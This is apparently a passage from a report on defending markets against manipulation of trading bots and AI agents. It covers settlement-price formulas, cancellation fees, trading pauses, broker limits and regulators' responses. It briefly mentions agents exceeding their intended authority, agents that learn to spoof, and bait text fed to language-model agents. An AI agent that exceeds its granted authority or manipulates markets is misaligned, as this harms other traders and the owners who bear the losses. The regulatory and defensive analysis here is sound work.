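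The researchers also let the spoofer probe for the hidden prices with one-unit orders. To earn more than it did without probing, it needed several attempts in each time step, and some of the probes traded by accident. They concluded that probing was not worth the effort and risk, but they tested only one probing method, in a simulation. Hiding waiting orders also does not protect a bot that reacts to trades, and a real exchange would have to persuade customers to trade without seeing the best price. The researchers avoided hiding a random number of prices because customers could not check that the exchange was following its own rule.

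Other economists have proposed charging for cancelled orders. Coscia made $1.4 million with more than 450,000 large orders, so a fee of about $3 on each would have taken all of that profit. Wang and Wellman cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq. A market maker that cancelled orders at that rate would pay 19 fees, nearly $60, for each order that traded. Critics warn that market makers would withdraw and that prices would take longer to recover from a crash.

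Exchanges can also pause trading. On 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. According to the official report on that day's crash, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One event cannot prove that the pause caused this, but it gave buyers time to return while automatic sellers could not trade. A pause can also keep honest traders from exiting their positions, and if the exchange publishes the price move that triggers it, a manipulator can try to set it off deliberately.

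### Reference prices that resist a push

People who already hold a contract depend on a settlement price that is hard to move. In 2021, the economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak studied how to calculate a reference price from trades made by people who profit from the result. They concluded that if the administrator cannot tell when a trader has split one order into many, the best simple formula is the volume-weighted average price, which counts each trade in proportion to its size.

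Suppose 99 honest trades of 10,000 tokens each take place at 2.00, and a manipulator buys 10,000 tokens at 2.02. If every trade counts equally, the average price is 2.0002, but the manipulator can raise it to about 2.01 by splitting the purchase into 100 small trades. If trades are weighted by volume, the average stays at 2.0002 however the manipulator splits the purchase.

Volume weighting works less well in a thin market, where one person can account for most of the trading. Wash trades can also distort it, and they cost little on a venue with low fees. A time-weighted average ignores volume. Signs of manipulation largely disappeared after Polymarket switched to one. This is the best live test of any defence here, but it covered only Bitcoin, one of the deepest crypto markets.

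### Refusing contracts that are easy to manipulate

Under the eCFR's *§ 38.200 Core Principle 3*, American futures exchanges may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify that a contract meets this standard or ask the CFTC to review it, but either way it must itself analyse the contract's settlement method and resistance to manipulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC regulatory developments on prediction markets and event contracts*.

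On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff reminded prediction markets of this duty in advisory 26-08. The agency presented the advisory as a way to encourage growth while restating existing obligations (*CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, reposted by Mondo Visione, 2026). The staff singled out sports contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group" (O'Boyle, *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*, 2026). They also asked exchanges to talk to the regulator before opening vulnerable markets (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026).

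Like a bet on one athlete, a price contract can depend on one person's actions. Thousands of people trade XRP, but one trader could decide whether it finishes "up" if $1 million is enough to do so. Dai and colleagues argue that short-duration contracts on asset prices raise exactly the concern that the American standard is meant to address.

Refusing to approve these contracts would remove benefits that exchanges see in them. In filings that Dai and colleagues quote, Cboe argued that its binary options would help retail investors who prefer simple products, and Nasdaq promised "a centralized forum for price discovery". These arguments are stronger for a contract that runs for a week than for one that closes in five minutes. The five-minute contract also improved greatly once Polymarket changed its settlement price, so a regulator could demand a better settlement formula before considering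 a ban.

In June the CFTC proposed further rules for event contracts in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets*, the proposed factors include a contract's particular risks of manipulation and weaknesses in its settlement. Core Principle 3 binds only CFTC-designated exchanges, so it gives no protection on a blockchain venue without that designation.

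### Limits, stop switches and records at the broker

Many agents trade through brokers, which already have to check orders. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to apply financial limits and block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The EU's MiFID II rules require firms that trade by algorithm to set maximum order sizes, have a kill function that cancels all their waiting orders, and keep records. These controls have operated in live markets for years, but they are meant to contain faulty programs and excessive losses. A 300-share order worth about $3,000 would pass almost any such limit.

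Unlike the designer or owner of a single agent, a broker can see when a thousand accounts send the same order at the same moment, and it could cap their combined purchases. It would then have to decide whose orders to delay, and it might hold back a thousand customers who were all responding to real news. No one has tested this use of broker limits, even in simulation.

A stop switch is better at preventing repeated losses than the first one. In the XRP episode, some owners reportedly shut their bots down in time. Records help after a loss. Prosecutors could compare Coscia's large and small orders because exchanges had kept both, whereas nobody outside Binance can say who bought the $1 million of XRP. For a language-model agent, a useful record would also include the text it read, since that may contain the bait.

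Regulators have so far applied existing duties to AI agents and written few new ones. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, includes trade execution among the uses of agents it describes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. In January 2026, it named agents exceeding their intended authority as one of the risks, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral, so they still apply when a broker hands a task to a model.

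A CFTC forum on 28 October 2026 considered whether and how the agency's rules should apply when agents trade for people. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, Law360 reported in *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He also asked who is accountable for the software's actions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).

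The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, went into more detail in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which covers pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourced systems. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if a computer sets any one parameter of the order, such as its size, even when a person intervenes. A firm whose language model proposes trades for an employee to approve would therefore still need the usual controls. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

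Britain is also relying on its current rulebook. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said that responsibility for regulated activities "must remain clear" and that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets. In July a review led by the FCA's Sheldon Mills advised against rushing into new rules. By then at least ten brokers and software vendors had connected AI agents to live client accounts, according to the Finance Magnates article *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*.

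Faster monitoring would help most if it could recognise bait, but current systems mainly look for known patterns of misconduct by people and firms. An FCA report summarised on the legal site Mondaq warns that these systems may miss manipulation that emerges when several agents interact, with no person directing it.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes software controls beside each trading model to block bad behaviour within milliseconds, and a second set of controls for the whole firm. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the system. The controls beside each model could enforce a size cap, and the regulators' agents could detect when programs at different brokers all respond to the same small price move. The paper illustrates the design with a case study of agents that learn to spoof. The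 design would require competing firms to share data about how their programs behave. Those data would need protection, because manipulators most want to know which programs react to which signals.
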